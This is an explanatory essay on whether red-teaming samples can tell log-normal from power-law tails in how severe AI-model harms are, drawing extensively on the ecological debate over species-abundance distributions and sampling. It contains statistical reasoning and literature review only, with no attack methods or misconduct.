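# Can red-team samples tell log-normal from power-law tails in the severity of AI harms?

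## Log-normal and power-law tails, and what separates them

Red teaming is the deliberate search, by people or programs, for inputs that make an AI system behave harmfully. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) gives a working definition of it as structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities, typically in a controlled setting with the developer's collaboration, and adds that the field has no consensus on the scope of such testing or how to assess it. The developer usually ends up with a file of harmful outputs, perhaps several thousand, each graded for how much harm it could do.

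The developer can use that file to describe a typical bad output. Estimating how bad a one-in-a-million output would be is much harder, because the file almost certainly does not contain one. The developer has to extrapolate, and the result depends on the shape they assume for the upper end of the distribution. Two common candidates are the log-normal distribution and the power law. They can be nearly impossible to tell apart over the range that a few thousand observations cover, but further out they can differ by a factor of thirty or more.

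Researchers in other fields have long debated whether their data are log-normal or follow a power law. The computer scientist Mitzenmacher wanted to know which of the two described the sizes of computer files, and reports in *A Brief History of Generative Models for Power Law and Lognormal Distributions* that the same dispute exists in economics, biology, chemistry, ecology and astronomy. The dispute over incomes goes back to at least the 1950s. The debate in ecology, which concerns how the individuals in a community are divided among its species and dates from the 1940s, is the closest to red teaming because ecologists also have only samples that miss much of what is rare.

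### Where counting runs out

Rare outputs matter because people and programs send language models billions of queries a day, as *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out. If a model answers a million queries a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output, it will produce one harmful output a day on average (the chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%). At a billion queries a day, the average is a thousand.

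Direct evaluation measures rare outcomes by sampling and counting. If each of N independent samples has probability p of exceeding a threshold, the expected number that exceed it is N times p. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) start from this product in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* to explain why direct evaluation loses resolution as the threshold rises. For 5,000 outputs and a probability of one in a million, the expected number is 0.005, so only about one in 200 sets of that size would contain any such case.

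A larger sample can capture rarer events, but some will still be too rare to measure. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying past conversations through an unreleased model to see how it would respond. The study used about 1.3 million conversations, but OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a run of a million, so OpenAI still considers red teaming and separate analysis of tail risks necessary.

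Red teaming finds extreme cases by steering towards them. Eshra and colleagues observe that automated red teaming reveals where and how a model fails, but not how probable the failure is. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to fit a distribution to the results. But log-normal and power-law tails would be hard to tell apart even if the developer had a random sample from the population in which "one in a million" is supposed to hold.

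### The two distributions

Severity is how much harm one output or event does, measured on a stated scale such as deaths, money or a rater's score. The mathematics below assumes that the scale has no upper limit, unlike a score from 1 to 5. If X is the severity of a randomly chosen output, its survival function, S(x), is the probability that X exceeds x. The one-in-a-million severity is the value of x at which S(x) equals 0.000001. The tail is the part of the distribution that holds the largest and rarest values. It has no definite starting point, so analysts choose a threshold u and study the observations above it, called exceedances.

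X has a log-normal distribution if its natural logarithm, ln X, has a normal distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The density is

f(x) = [1 / (xσ√(2π))] · exp(−(ln x − μ)² / 2σ²)

and the survival function is S(x) = 1 − Φ((ln x − μ)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The median is e^μ. The spread works by multiplication: one standard deviation up or down means multiplying or dividing by e^σ, which for σ = 2 is a factor of about 7.4.

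X has a power-law tail if, above some threshold u,

S(x) = S(u) · (x/u)^(−α)

The number α is the tail exponent, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. When the formula holds from the smallest value upwards, the distribution is called a Pareto distribution. The density falls as x to the power −(α + 1), and some authors call α + 1 the exponent. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) use this convention in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, so the exponent they describe as typically between 2 and 3 corresponds to an α between 1 and 2 here. They also stress that few real quantities follow a power law over their whole range. A power-law claim therefore has to include the threshold above which it holds.

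Log-normal and power-law tails can each arise from a simple process, and the two processes are very similar. If a quantity is repeatedly multiplied by independent random factors, its logarithm is a sum of independent random terms. By the central limit theorem, that sum tends towards a normal distribution, so the quantity tends towards a log-normal. Economists know this as Gibrat's law of proportional growth.

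A multiplicative process can produce a power law if its values cannot fall below a minimum. In an example that Mitzenmacher takes from the study of incomes, a person's income halves with probability 2/3 and doubles with probability 1/3 at each step, but can never drop below a minimum m. Incomes tend to fall toward m, but occasionally one doubles several times in a row. In equilibrium, half of the people are in the lowest income class, a quarter in the next, and an eighth in the one above that, so each doubling of income halves the share of people who have reached it. The survival function is therefore m/x, a power law with α = 1. Without the minimum, the same process gives a log-normal.

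The floor can be very low. Malevergne, Pisarenko and Sornette (2009), in *Gibrat's law for cities*, describe a version in which a small positive amount is added at each step. If the quantity would otherwise tend to shrink, any such amount, however tiny, turns the log-normal into a power law. The exponent is the α at which the average of a^α equals 1, so it depends only on the random growth factor a. (The halving and doubling above give α = 1, since 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 2 = 1.) A power-law tail can also appear without a floor if the growth processes have been running for different lengths of time. Mitzenmacher shows that when those times follow an exponential distribution, the mixture can match a log-normal through the body and a power law in the tail.

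So we can't tell whether a kind of harm has a log-normal or a power-law tail just from knowing that it grows by multiplication, or that a log-normal fits the bulk of the data well.

### Why they look alike

Analysts usually plot such data on log-log axes, with the logarithm of x on the horizontal axis and the logarithm of the density or of S(x) on the vertical axis. A power law is a straight line on such a plot, with slope −(α + 1) when the density is plotted.

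For the log-normal, take logarithms of the density:

ln f(x) = −ln x − (ln x − μ)² / 2σ² + constant

Differentiating with respect to ln x gives the slope on the plot:

slope = −1 − (ln x − μ)/σ²

This slope changes with x, so the log-normal is a curve. When x grows by a factor λ, the slope changes by ln λ/σ², which is small when σ is large, even for a large λ. With σ = 2, the slope steepens by about 0.58 for each tenfold increase in x. With σ = 3.4, it steepens by only 0.6 over three tenfold increases, and scatter in the data will easily hide that bend. With σ = 1.25, a value estimated for the sizes of American cities, the slope changes by 2.9 over two tenfold increases, which is easy to see.

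Malevergne and colleagues give figures half as large for the same cases (0.3 where σ = 3.4, and 1.5 where σ = 1.25). The difference arises because they write the density as x to a power that depends on x, and that power changes half as fast as the slope of the curve. Either way, a log-normal with a σ of a few units can pass for a power law over several factors of ten.

*The invariances of power law size distributions* (2016) notes that, on a log-log plot, the slope of a log-normal density at any fixed x approaches −1 as σ grows without limit. A log-normal can also mimic a steeper power law, but only some way above its median. Its slope is −2.1 where ln x − μ equals 1.1σ², which for σ = 2 is at about 80 times the median. The resemblance is therefore closest where an analyst has the least data to check it. For a long time, the standard evidence for a power law was a straight line on a log-log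 plot. Clauset and colleagues found that fitting such lines by least squares produces large systematic errors, and analysts now use formal tests instead.

For a log-normal, the mean of X^k is exp(kμ + k²σ²/2), which is finite for every k, so the mean and variance always exist. For a power law, the mean of X^k is finite only when k is less than α, so the variance is infinite if α is 2 or less, and the mean is also infinite if α is 1 or less. When the mean is infinite, the sample average never settles but keeps climbing as data accumulate, jumping whenever a new largest value arrives. Actual harms are finite, so an α below 1 implies that the average depends mostly on the tail's upper limit.

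### One sample, two extrapolations

If severity follows a log-normal with μ = 0 and σ = 2, the median is 1, the 90th percentile is about 13 and the 99th is about 105. A power-law tail through those last two points has an α of ln 10 / ln 8.08, or about 1.10, because severity rises by a factor of 8.08 while the survival function falls by a factor of ten. The two curves stay close between the 90th and 99th percentiles but diverge beyond the 99th. For example, 3.6% of outputs exceed a severity of 37 under the log-normal, compared with 3.2% under the power law.

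| Share of outputs above this severity | Log-normal | Power law | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 13 | 13 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 105 | 105 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 480 | 850 | 1.8 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,700 | 6,800 | 4 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5,100 | 55,000 | 11 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13,000 | 450,000 | 33 |

If one unit of severity is $1,000 of damage, the one-in-a-million output causes $13 million in damage under the log-normal and $450 million under the power law.

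The gap arises because the log-normal's survival function curves downward on log-log axes, while the power law's is straight. The log-normal's local tail exponent rises from about 0.88 at the 90th percentile to 1.33 at the 99th and about 2.5 at the one-in-a-million point. The power law's exponent is 1.10 throughout, roughly the average of the log-normal's values at the 90th and 99th percentiles.

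In a sample of 5,000 outputs, the expected number with a severity above about 480, the 99.9th percentile of the log-normal, is 5 under the log-normal and about 9 under the power law. Counts this small vary a lot from sample to sample, and a true log-normal would produce nine or more such outputs about 7% of the time, so seeing nine would be only weak evidence for a power law. Mitzenmacher gave the same warning about computer files, noting that both distributions may fit today's few very large files well enough, but their predictions may still diverge as larger files become common.

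The averages of the two distributions diverge earlier in the tail than their percentiles do. Among the worst tenth of outputs, those with severity above 13, mean severity is about 56 under the log-normal and about 140 under the power law. Most of the difference comes from outputs so rare that a sample of thousands would usually contain few or none. The choice of tail therefore affects a developer's estimate of total expected harm, even if the developer isn't asking about the one-in-a-million case.

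### Heaviness, family and the size of the extremes

Arguments about tails tend to conflate three questions: whether a tail is heavy, which family it belongs to, and how large some extreme quantile is (a quantile is the severity that a stated share of outputs exceeds). Answering one helps much less with the others than people expect.

Many writers use "heavy-tailed" loosely, but the term has a formal definition. *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, a textbook by Nair, Wierman and Zwart, defines a tail as heavy if S(x) eventually becomes much larger than e^(−cx), the tail of an exponential distribution, for every positive c. Both the log-normal and the power law meet this condition, so evidence that AI harms are heavy-tailed does not favor either one. It is also little guide to how large the extreme harms are. Because the definition concerns only what happens as x goes to infinity, a log-normal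 with σ = 0.1 counts as heavy-tailed, even though its one-in-a-million value is only 1.6 times its median. The one-in-a-million value of an exponential distribution, which is not heavy-tailed, is about 20 times its median.

Regular variation separates the two families. A distribution is regularly varying if, far enough out, multiplying x by a fixed t multiplies S(x) by a fixed t^(−α). *Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization* (2013) describes a nested set of tail classes, with heavy-tailed distributions outermost and regularly varying ones innermost. The innermost class includes the Pareto but not the log-normal. In the example above, doubling the severity under the power law with α = 1.10 leaves 47% of the probability of exceeding it, whatever the starting point. Under the log-normal, doubling from the 90th percentile leaves 52%, while doubling from the one-in-a-million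 point leaves 17%, and the figure keeps falling towards zero as the starting point rises.

Malevergne and colleagues wrote partly to correct a claim by experienced researchers, made in a dispute over city sizes, that log-normal and power-law distributions are both regularly varying and so have similar tails. *Scale-free networks are rare* (2018) similarly points out, for networks, that a log-normal "can exhibit very heavy tails" without being scale-free. In a scale-free distribution, doubling the threshold always divides the probability of exceeding it by the same factor.

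But the family describes how the tail behaves in the limit, and the developer is asking about one-in-a-million harms. A power law that starts at 1 with α = 5 has a one-in-a-million value of about 16, while the log-normal in the table has one of 13,000. The power law eventually overtakes the log-normal, but only at probabilities near one in 10^85, and no deployment will produce that many outputs. Learning only that harms follow a power law is therefore no more reason for alarm than learning only that they follow a log-normal. The exponent, σ and the threshold also matter.

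The developer therefore needs the quantile, which is uncertain even when the family is known. Suppose the tail in the worked example is a power law, and the developer estimates α from the 500 exceedances above 13 in a sample of 5,000. Clauset and colleagues give the standard error as α divided by the square root of the number of exceedances, which here is about 0.05. Two standard errors either way put α between 1.00 and 1.20, and the one-in-a-million severity between roughly 190,000 and 1.25 million. A colleague who fits a log-normal to a sample of 5,000 from the log-normal in the table would get a much narrower interval, about 11,000 to 16,400. The two intervals are far apart, and neither includes any uncertainty about the family. The log-normal interval is narrower only because the fit uses all 5,000 outputs, most of them ordinary, to estimate μ and σ, and infers the extremes from those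 estimates.

Nair and colleagues call it naive to expect to recover an exact heavy-tailed distribution from data. They recommend estimating only the tail, using several complementary methods. How well that can work depends on how far beyond the data the estimate must extend. If the two curves meet at the 1-in-10,000 and 1-in-100,000 points instead of the 90th and 99th percentiles, their one-in-a-million values are about 13,500 and 15,100, a difference of 12%, so the choice of family hardly matters at that distance. But a sample would need about a million outputs to include even ten beyond the 1-in-100,000 point.

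## What an incomplete sample shows of species abundances

A species abundance distribution gives the number of species in a community that have one individual, the number that have two, and so on. In almost every community a few species are common and most are rare. Ecologists want to know the distribution's exact shape, partly because they use it to estimate how many species a place holds, including the ones nobody has found. They usually infer the shape from a partial count, such as the catch from a trap or the trees in a plot of forest.

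### The log-series

In the 1930s C. B. Williams ran a light trap at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station north of London. In four years it caught 15,609 moths of 240 species in the families he studied. The most common species accounted for 2,349 moths, and 35 species were caught only once. Steven Corbet of the British Museum had seen a similar pattern in butterflies from Malaya, where the number of species with n specimens was close to C/n, for some constant C. That rule can't hold for every n, because the terms C/n add up to infinity, which would require infinitely many species.

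The statistician R. A. Fisher found a formula that avoids the problem, and the three men published it together. In the log-series of Fisher, Corbet and Williams (1943), in *The Relation Between the Number of Species and the Number of Individuals*, the expected number of species with n individuals is

D · xⁿ / n

Here x is a number slightly below 1 that rises with the size of the sample, and D is a constant that Williams called the index of diversity. (Ecologists write it as α, but D avoids confusion with the tail exponent.) For rare species the factor xⁿ is close to 1, so the curve follows Corbet's rule. For very common species it shrinks exponentially, which keeps both totals finite. If N is the number of individuals in the sample and S the number of species, then

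N = Dx / (1 − x)  and  S = D · ln(1 + N/D)

The two totals therefore fix the whole curve. For the moths, D is 40.2 and x is 0.9974. The formula gives 40 singletons (species represented by one individual), against 35 in the trap, and 117 species with ten or fewer individuals, against 115. It also fitted much smaller samples, down to those from an eighth of a year, which averaged 440 moths. It fitted less well for a family of plant bugs from the same trap, giving 12 singletons against the 18 observed.

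Under the log-series, doubling a large catch adds D · ln 2 new species, about 28 for these moths, however large the catch already is. Williams extended the observed curve and estimated that the trap would have caught all 681 British species in the families he was studying after about 1.8 billion insects, or nearly half a million years. The estimate would be very different if the abundances of the unseen species followed a different distribution.

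Corbet also suggested using the log-series to check collectors, since a collection that didn't fit it might have been gathered selectively. But a bad fit could also mean that the community itself doesn't follow a log-series, so a single collection can't test both the shape of the community and the fairness of the sampling.

### Preston's veil line

Frank Preston offered another explanation in *The Commonness, and Rarity, of Species* (1948). He grouped species by abundance into "octaves", each spanning a doubling in the number of individuals per species: 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and so on. A log-normal distribution is a symmetric bell on this scale, and Preston found most of a bell in his largest collections. In *The Canonical Distribution of Commonness and Rarity* (1962), he wrote that in a sufficiently large collection, individuals "often tended to be distributed among the species according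 to a lognormal law".

Preston argued that a small collection comes from the same bell curve but lacks its left side, because species too rare to yield one specimen do not appear. He called the cutoff the veil line. If it falls to the right of the peak, the visible part of the curve only slopes downwards and looks much like a log-series. Doubling the sample doubles the expected count of every species, which reveals one more octave of the curve.

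Williams, who had helped to introduce the log-series, concluded in *The Relative Abundance of Different Species in a Wild Animal Population* (1953) that it and the log-normal are practically indistinguishable in small samples, and looked for ways to separate them in large ones. One way is to follow the number of singletons as the sample grows. Under the log-series it climbs towards D and stays there, whereas under the log-normal it climbs until the sample contains about half of the species and then falls. Williams had by then run the trap for another four years. Singletons averaged 36 in an eighth of a year and 42 in a year, then fell slightly, to an average of 39.5 in four years and a count of 38 in the full eight.

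Williams thought it more promising to look at the shape of the distribution within one large sample. He grouped species by abundance into classes that triple in width (1, 2–4, 5–13, 14–40 and so on), so he did not have to split species between classes as Preston did. A log-series cannot form much of a peak on this scale, because no class can hold more than about 10% more species than the first. The eight-year catch of 32,853 moths from 285 species had 38 species in the first class and 67 in the fourth. A log-series with the same totals would have about 46 in the fourth.

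This is fairly good evidence against the log-series, at least for the pooled catch, but weaker evidence for the log-normal. Williams pointed out that the log-normal has three adjustable constants and the log-series two, so the log-normal would automatically fit better without explaining more. The moth community also changes from year to year, so eight years of trapping are not simply a bigger sample of one year's moths.

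### From the community to the catch

Preston's veil is an informal picture of sampling. The exact version starts from thinning, in which every individual has the same probability r of entering the sample, independently of the others. If a species has m individuals in the community, the probability that n of them enter the sample is binomial:

P(n) = [m! / (n!(m − n)!)] · rⁿ · (1 − r)^(m − n)

Setting n to zero gives the probability of missing the species entirely, (1 − r)^m. At a sampling rate of 1%, this probability is about 0.90 for a species with 10 individuals, 0.37 for one with 100 and 0.00004 for one with 1,000. A species needs about 69 individuals for an even chance of appearing. The chance rises from 10% to 90% between about 10 and 230 individuals, or about four and a half octaves, so the veil is a gradient rather than a line. As long as r is small, changing it moves the gradient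 along the axis but barely affects its width in octaves.

Thinning also distorts the counts of the rare species that do appear in the sample. A species with 10 individuals has an expected count of 0.1 at this rate, but if it appears at all, it almost always appears once. An ecologist who multiplies by 100 to undo the sampling will then estimate that it has 100 individuals, ten times the true number.

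When r is small, the binomial is very close to a Poisson distribution whose mean is the expected count, λ = rm:

P(n) = e^(−λ) · λⁿ / n!

Species differ in abundance, so λ differs between them. If f(λ) is the distribution of λ across species, the proportion of species with n individuals in the sample is the average of the Poisson formula over f:

P(n) = ∫ [e^(−λ) · λⁿ / n!] · f(λ) dλ

Each assumption about f gives a different distribution of counts. Fisher took f to be a gamma distribution, a simple family for positive quantities with a shape k and a scale θ. The average is then a negative binomial:

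P(n) = [Γ(k + n) / (Γ(k) · n!)] · θⁿ / (1 + θ)^(k + n)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-whole numbers. The smaller k is, the more unequal the species are. When Fisher fitted this formula to Corbet's butterflies, k came out too small to distinguish from zero. As k approaches zero, the first factor approaches k/n and the second approaches xⁿ, with x = θ/(1 + θ). Multiplying by the total number of species gives D · xⁿ/n, the log-series, where D is k times that total. The limit is an idealisation, as Fisher knew: k cannot be exactly zero, because the total number of species is finite. It stands in for a community with a great many species so rare that each has little chance of entering the sample.

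Further thinning multiplies θ by the sampling rate and leaves k unchanged, so a negative binomial remains a negative binomial. A log-series also remains a log-series, with the same D but a smaller x. The same formula could therefore fit both a four-year catch and a catch from an eighth of a year.

Under Preston's hypothesis, f is log-normal instead, and the average is the Poisson log-normal. The integral has no simple closed form. In 1974 M. G. Bulmer worked out how to fit this distribution to species counts, so ecologists no longer had to fit a bell curve with its left side cut off. According to an R manual page on RDocumentation, a sampling intensity ν adds ln ν to μ and does not affect σ. Grotan and Engen note in *MLE for Poisson lognormal distribution* that the fraction of species the sample reveals is one minus the Poisson log-normal probability of a zero.

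Suppose a community has 1,000 species whose abundances are log-normal with a median of 100 individuals and σ = 2. About two-thirds of the species then have between 14 and 740 individuals. The table gives the expected number of species in each of Williams's classes at three sampling rates.

| Sampling rate | Not seen | 1 | 2–4 | 5–13 | 14–40 | 41–121 | Over 121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 108 | 83 | 158 | 210 | 198 | 137 | 106 |
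| 1% | 412 | 168 | 188 | 133 | 66 | 24 | 8 |
| 0.1% | 773 | 124 | 71 | 25 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

The bell shape is clear at 10%. Only a slight hump is left at 1%, and at 0.1% the numbers fall from the first class onwards, although the community is the same in all three rows. Callaghan, Borda-de-Água and colleagues (2023) make the same point with simulated samples in *Unveiling global species abundance distributions*. They stress that the sampled shape may be qualitatively different from the underlying one, and that this can happen with both gamma and log-normal abundances. An ecologist who sees a falling curve therefore can't infer that the community's distribution has no hump.

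### Dewdney's objection

In 1998 the mathematician and computer scientist A. K. Dewdney argued that the veil line was a mistake. Dewdney (2000) repeated the argument in *A Dynamical Model of Communities and a New Species-Abundance Distribution*, calling Preston's claim "fundamentally wrong". A sample does not lose every species below some abundance and keep every species above it, so the boundary should be a sloping S-shaped curve, as the thinning formula confirms.

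Dewdney, however, held that random sampling can change a distribution's parameters but never its formula. If so, a sample from a log-normal community would also have a complete log-normal distribution, with fewer species in the lowest abundance classes than in the next ones up. None of the 50 field surveys he had collected showed this pattern, and he declared the log-normal "effectively dead" as a description of natural abundances.

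That conclusion doesn't follow, because Dewdney's rule applies to expected counts, whereas a survey records whole numbers and leaves out species with a count of zero. If abundances are log-normal, the expected counts λ are also log-normal, with the same σ. But when the median λ is 0.1, as in the last row of the table, most species have an expected count below one, and most of those don't appear in the survey.

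The 50 surveys are also a poor test because Dewdney looked for the hump on a linear axis, with a separate bar for each number of individuals. On that axis, a log-normal peaks at its median divided by e^(σ²), which for σ = 2 is about one fifty-fifth of the median. Even the 10% sample in the table, which forms an obvious bell on a logarithmic scale, has 83 species with one individual, 64 with two and 51 with three, so Dewdney would have seen it as another case against the log-normal.

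In 2007 the ecologist Ryan Chisholm tried to reconcile the two views in *Sampling Species Abundance Distributions*. They are compatible if we distinguish expected counts from observed counts. Sampling shifts the distribution of expected counts to the left without changing its shape, as Dewdney's theory requires. Most species whose expected count falls below one are missing from the observed counts, which is roughly what Preston had in mind.

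The accuracy of the veil line as an approximation depends on the width of the bell curve and where the line cuts it. With σ = 2, the middle 95% of species span about eleven octaves, so a gradient of four and a half octaves is narrow enough to resemble a line. In the example above, a sharp cut at 69 individuals would hide 427 species at the 1% rate, close to the correct 412. At 0.1%, the cut moves to about 693 individuals and would leave 166 species visible, whereas the sample would contain 227. Preston's veil line approximates the general shape well, but estimating the number of unseen species requires the Poisson log-normal.

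The word "shape" still causes confusion in this literature. *Spatial scaling of species abundance distributions*, by Borda-de-Água, Borges and colleagues, summarises the theory as finding that a random sample's distribution has a shape similar to the whole region's. Callaghan and colleagues, some of whom also worked on that paper, warn that the two distributions can look quite different. Both claims can be true if "shape" means the mathematical family in the first and the visible curve in the second.

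### When the sampling is not random

All of this assumes that each individual has the same chance of entering the sample, which is often untrue of real collecting. Williams ran a second trap for one autumn, on a roof about 400 yards from the first and overlooking more varied vegetation. For one family of moths, it gave an index of diversity of 11.4, compared with 8.5 for the trap in the fields, a difference he judged probably real. Corbet's Malayan collector stopped taking every specimen of a species after the 24th. This hides the abundances of common species but not those of rare ones, the reverse of what thinning does.

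Clumping is a further problem with trees. Borda-de-Água and colleagues examined a 50-hectare plot of rainforest in Panama, counting trees with trunks at least 10 centimetres across. On a logarithmic scale, the distribution for one hectare falls steadily, while the distribution for all 50 has a hump. Thinning alone can't account for this change, though it looks like Preston's veil lifting, because one hectare of clumped trees is not a random 2% of the plot. When the researchers extrapolated to larger areas, the hump moved towards higher abundances as expected, but a second peak grew at species with only one tree. Wider surveys keep adding rare species, so the distribution may never become a clean bell curve.

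### The end that sampling hides

Random thinning hides rare species, at the lower end of the distribution, but affects the upper end much less. A species with an expected count of 100 will nearly always appear with between 80 and 120 individuals, so the order and relative sizes of the most common species survive fairly well. The expected counts also keep the exponent of a power-law tail or the σ of a log-normal distribution.

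Fisher's side and Preston's disagreed mostly about rare species, and their argument was not about power laws. The factor xⁿ makes the log-series eventually fall off exponentially, so its upper tail is lighter even than a log-normal's. For Williams's moths, this exponential decline starts to matter at a few hundred individuals per species.

Still, losing the lower end makes it harder to tell a log-normal from a power law, because the hump is the most obvious difference between them. In the 0.1% sample above, the expected numbers of species with one, two, three and four individuals are 124, 41, 19 and 11. A power law whose frequencies fall as n^(−1.75) gives 124, 37, 18 and 11. The two differ clearly only among the most common species, where the power law predicts about 23 species with more than 13 individuals and the thinned log-normal about 8. Those species still appear in a thinned sample,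 but there are never many of them. Only 35 of the 240 moth species Williams caught had more than 100 individuals after four years of trapping.

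## What abundance surveys have settled about the distribution

Ecologists have tried to overcome the limits of a single trap or plot by fitting the rival distributions to hundreds or thousands of communities at once.

Ulrich, Ollik and Ugland made one of the larger early comparisons in 2010, using about 500 communities. They found that the log-normal fitted best in fully censused communities, while the log-series and the Zipf distribution fitted best where sampling was incomplete. (The Zipf is the discrete power law, fitted here to all species, including those with a single individual.) Preston's veil line would lead us to expect roughly this difference between complete and incomplete samples.

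### One parameter or two

Baldridge and colleagues (2016) reached a different result in a much larger study, *An extensive comparison of species-abundance distribution models*. They compiled counts from 16,209 communities, covering nearly 50 million individual trees, birds, mammals, fish, butterflies, spiders and other organisms. They fitted four distributions to each community by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameter values that make the observed counts most probable. The logarithm of that probability is the log-likelihood, and a higher value means a closer fit.

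| Distribution | Fitted parameters | Average log-likelihood, relative to the best | Share of sites where it ranked first after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson log-normal | 2 | 0 | about 12% |
| Negative binomial | 2 | 0 | about 12% |
| Log-series | 1 | −0.8 | 69.2% |
| Zipf | 1 | −5 | 6.0% |

With a gap of 0.8, the counts are about twice as probable under the two-parameter distributions as under the log-series, and with a gap of 5 they are about 140 times as probable.

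The last column ranks the distributions differently because it includes a penalty for each parameter. A distribution with more parameters can fit more of the noise in a single sample, so Baldridge and colleagues compared the fits with a corrected version of the Akaike information criterion (AICc). It subtracts one unit of log-likelihood per parameter in a large sample and more in a small one. An average gain of 0.8 in log-likelihood is smaller than this penalty, so the log-series usually ranks first. Without the penalty, the log-normal and the negative binomial would lead.

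The Zipf fits worse than the log-series regardless of the penalty for extra parameters, because both have one parameter. Its log-likelihood is 4.2 units lower on average, a factor of about 67 in probability. It fit consistently well only for spiders and their relatives, which supplied 25 of the sites.

AICc also gives each of the four distributions a weight, a measure of relative support, and the weights add up to 100%. The log-series never had more than about 75% at any site, and Baldridge and colleagues conclude that its lead was never decisive. But much of that limit is arithmetic, and even a community that followed the log-series exactly would not produce a decisive result. The log-series is a limiting case of the negative binomial, so the negative binomial can always fit at least as well and scores worse only because AICc penalizes its extra parameter. With many species, the penalty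 leaves the negative binomial with at least 37% (e⁻¹) of the log-series's weight, which caps the log-series at about 73%. The cap is somewhat higher where species are few.

If every community followed a log-series, large-sample theory suggests that the negative binomial's extra parameter would raise the log-likelihood by about 0.25 per site on average, by fitting noise. The actual average increase was 0.8, so some of these communities probably depart from the log-series, even though few sites could show it alone. Bird communities are likely candidates, since both two-parameter distributions did well in the North American Breeding Bird Survey.

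The log-series' 69.2% share also depends on which surveys were available. Nearly two-thirds of the sites (10,355 of 16,209) are plots from the US Forest Service's forest inventory, where the Poisson log-normal almost never fit best. A collection with more bird surveys and fewer forest plots would have given the log-series a smaller share.

### What counts as a full census

Baldridge and colleagues offer four possible reasons for their disagreement with Ulrich, Ollik and Ugland. One is that Ulrich's team binned the data and fitted curves to plots of species ranked by abundance, which is less reliable than maximum likelihood. Another is that the team used a continuous log-normal, although surveys count whole individuals.

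The most serious criticism is that their statistical criteria for identifying fully censused communities tended to exclude those with many singletons, which a log-series fits well. If so, the finding that log-normals describe complete censuses is partly circular. The fourth reason is that in Baldridge's own data, the near-complete censuses were of trees and the other samples mostly of animals, so a difference between the two could come from either the organisms or the sampling.

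To test complete censuses, Baldridge and colleagues used two forest datasets in which surveyors aimed to count every tree above a minimum trunk diameter. In both, the log-series was most often the best fit. This is evidence against the idea that a full count always reveals a log-normal. It is weaker evidence about the forests as a whole, because a complete count of a small plot is still a small sample of the surrounding forest.

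### Larger areas and the log-normal

Surveys that cover larger areas have tended to favour the log-normal. In 2014, Connolly and colleagues compared the Poisson log-normal with the negative binomial across many marine communities. According to Baldridge and colleagues, the log-normal fitted substantially better, and its advantage was greatest when Connolly's team combined samples over large areas. Connolly's team also simulated communities under neutral theory, which assumes that individuals of every species have the same chances of reproducing and dying. The negative binomial fitted the simulated communities better, so the team concluded that real marine communities are not neutral.

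Callaghan and colleagues used about 1.38 billion records, dated from 1900 to 2019, from the Global Biodiversity Information Facility, a database that pools museum specimens, scientific surveys and amateur sightings. For each of 39 classes of organisms, such as birds, mammals and insects, they counted the records of every species in successive 20-year windows and fitted a log-series, a negative binomial and a Poisson log-normal to the counts.

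In the final window, the Poisson log-normal fitted best in 38 of the 39 classes. The result was less certain in the earlier windows, which had fewer records. By about 2000, the bird records showed a complete hump, while the insect records still declined from the first octave onward. The log-normal was the best of the three models even for insects, but the evidence for it was stronger in classes where the hump had appeared. It also fitted best for the world's trees, although earlier work in the Amazon had favoured the log-series or the negative binomial.

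The database counts records, and a common bird gets fewer records per individual than a rare one that birdwatchers travel to see. Callaghan and colleagues checked this bias in birds because they are the only class with independent estimates of global abundance for most species. The number of records rose roughly as the square root of the number of birds. In simulations, a bias towards rare species favoured the negative binomial, so this bias probably didn't produce the log-normal result, at least for birds.

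If the number of records rises as the square root of abundance, a log-normal distribution stays log-normal with half the σ, and a power law stays a power law with twice the α. In either case, record counts would make the most common species look much less extreme than they are.

None of the three candidates was a power law. The log-series and the negative binomial both eventually fall off exponentially, so the Poisson log-normal was the only one with a heavy tail. It would probably have fit a community with a power-law tail better than the other two as well. The study also measured fit mainly by the correlation between the observed and predicted numbers of species in each octave, which depends mostly on the octaves with the most species and very little on the few most abundant species. The 38 classes are therefore good evidence for a log-normal over a log-series at global scale, but not for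 a log-normal over a power law.

### The commonest species

Williamson and Gaston (2005) argued that the log-normal's upper tail is too heavy to describe species abundances satisfactorily. In two nearly complete counts, of Britain's breeding birds and of the trees in the 50-hectare Panama plot, they found that abundances were skewed to the left on a logarithmic scale, where a log-normal would be symmetrical. They attributed the skew to a shortage of extremely common species, not a surplus of rare ones. The global bird records have a similar skew, although Callaghan and colleagues caution that their proxy for abundance is too rough to settle such a detail.

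Williamson and Gaston also rejected the usual theoretical argument for a log-normal. They wrote that the central limit theorem predicts log-normal abundances within a species but gives no reason to expect them across species. *Macroecological patterns in experimental microbial communities* (2025) reports that the abundance of a single taxon across replicate communities followed a gamma distribution, while the average abundances of different taxa were well described by a log-normal. Microbes therefore seem to show the opposite pattern, and the theorem may be a poor guide to abundances both within and across taxa.

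Alroy (2015), in *The shape of terrestrial abundance distributions*, tested the upper end by fitting six distributions to 1,055 samples of trees, bats, birds, frogs, ants and other land organisms and checking how well each predicted the share of individuals belonging to the most common species. The log-normal typically overestimated this share by about 3 percentage points, the log-series by about 1.6 and the Zipf by 13. This supports Williamson and Gaston's view that even a log-normal has too many very common species.

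Alroy preferred a distribution of his own, the double geometric, in which species divide up two resources unequally. Its typical error for the most common species was only 0.2 percentage points. Overall, it fit about as well as the log-normal and the log-series, but Alroy preferred it because it better predicted the most common species and the median abundance. The double geometric has two parameters, and Alroy, unlike Baldridge and colleagues, did not penalize distributions for their number of parameters.

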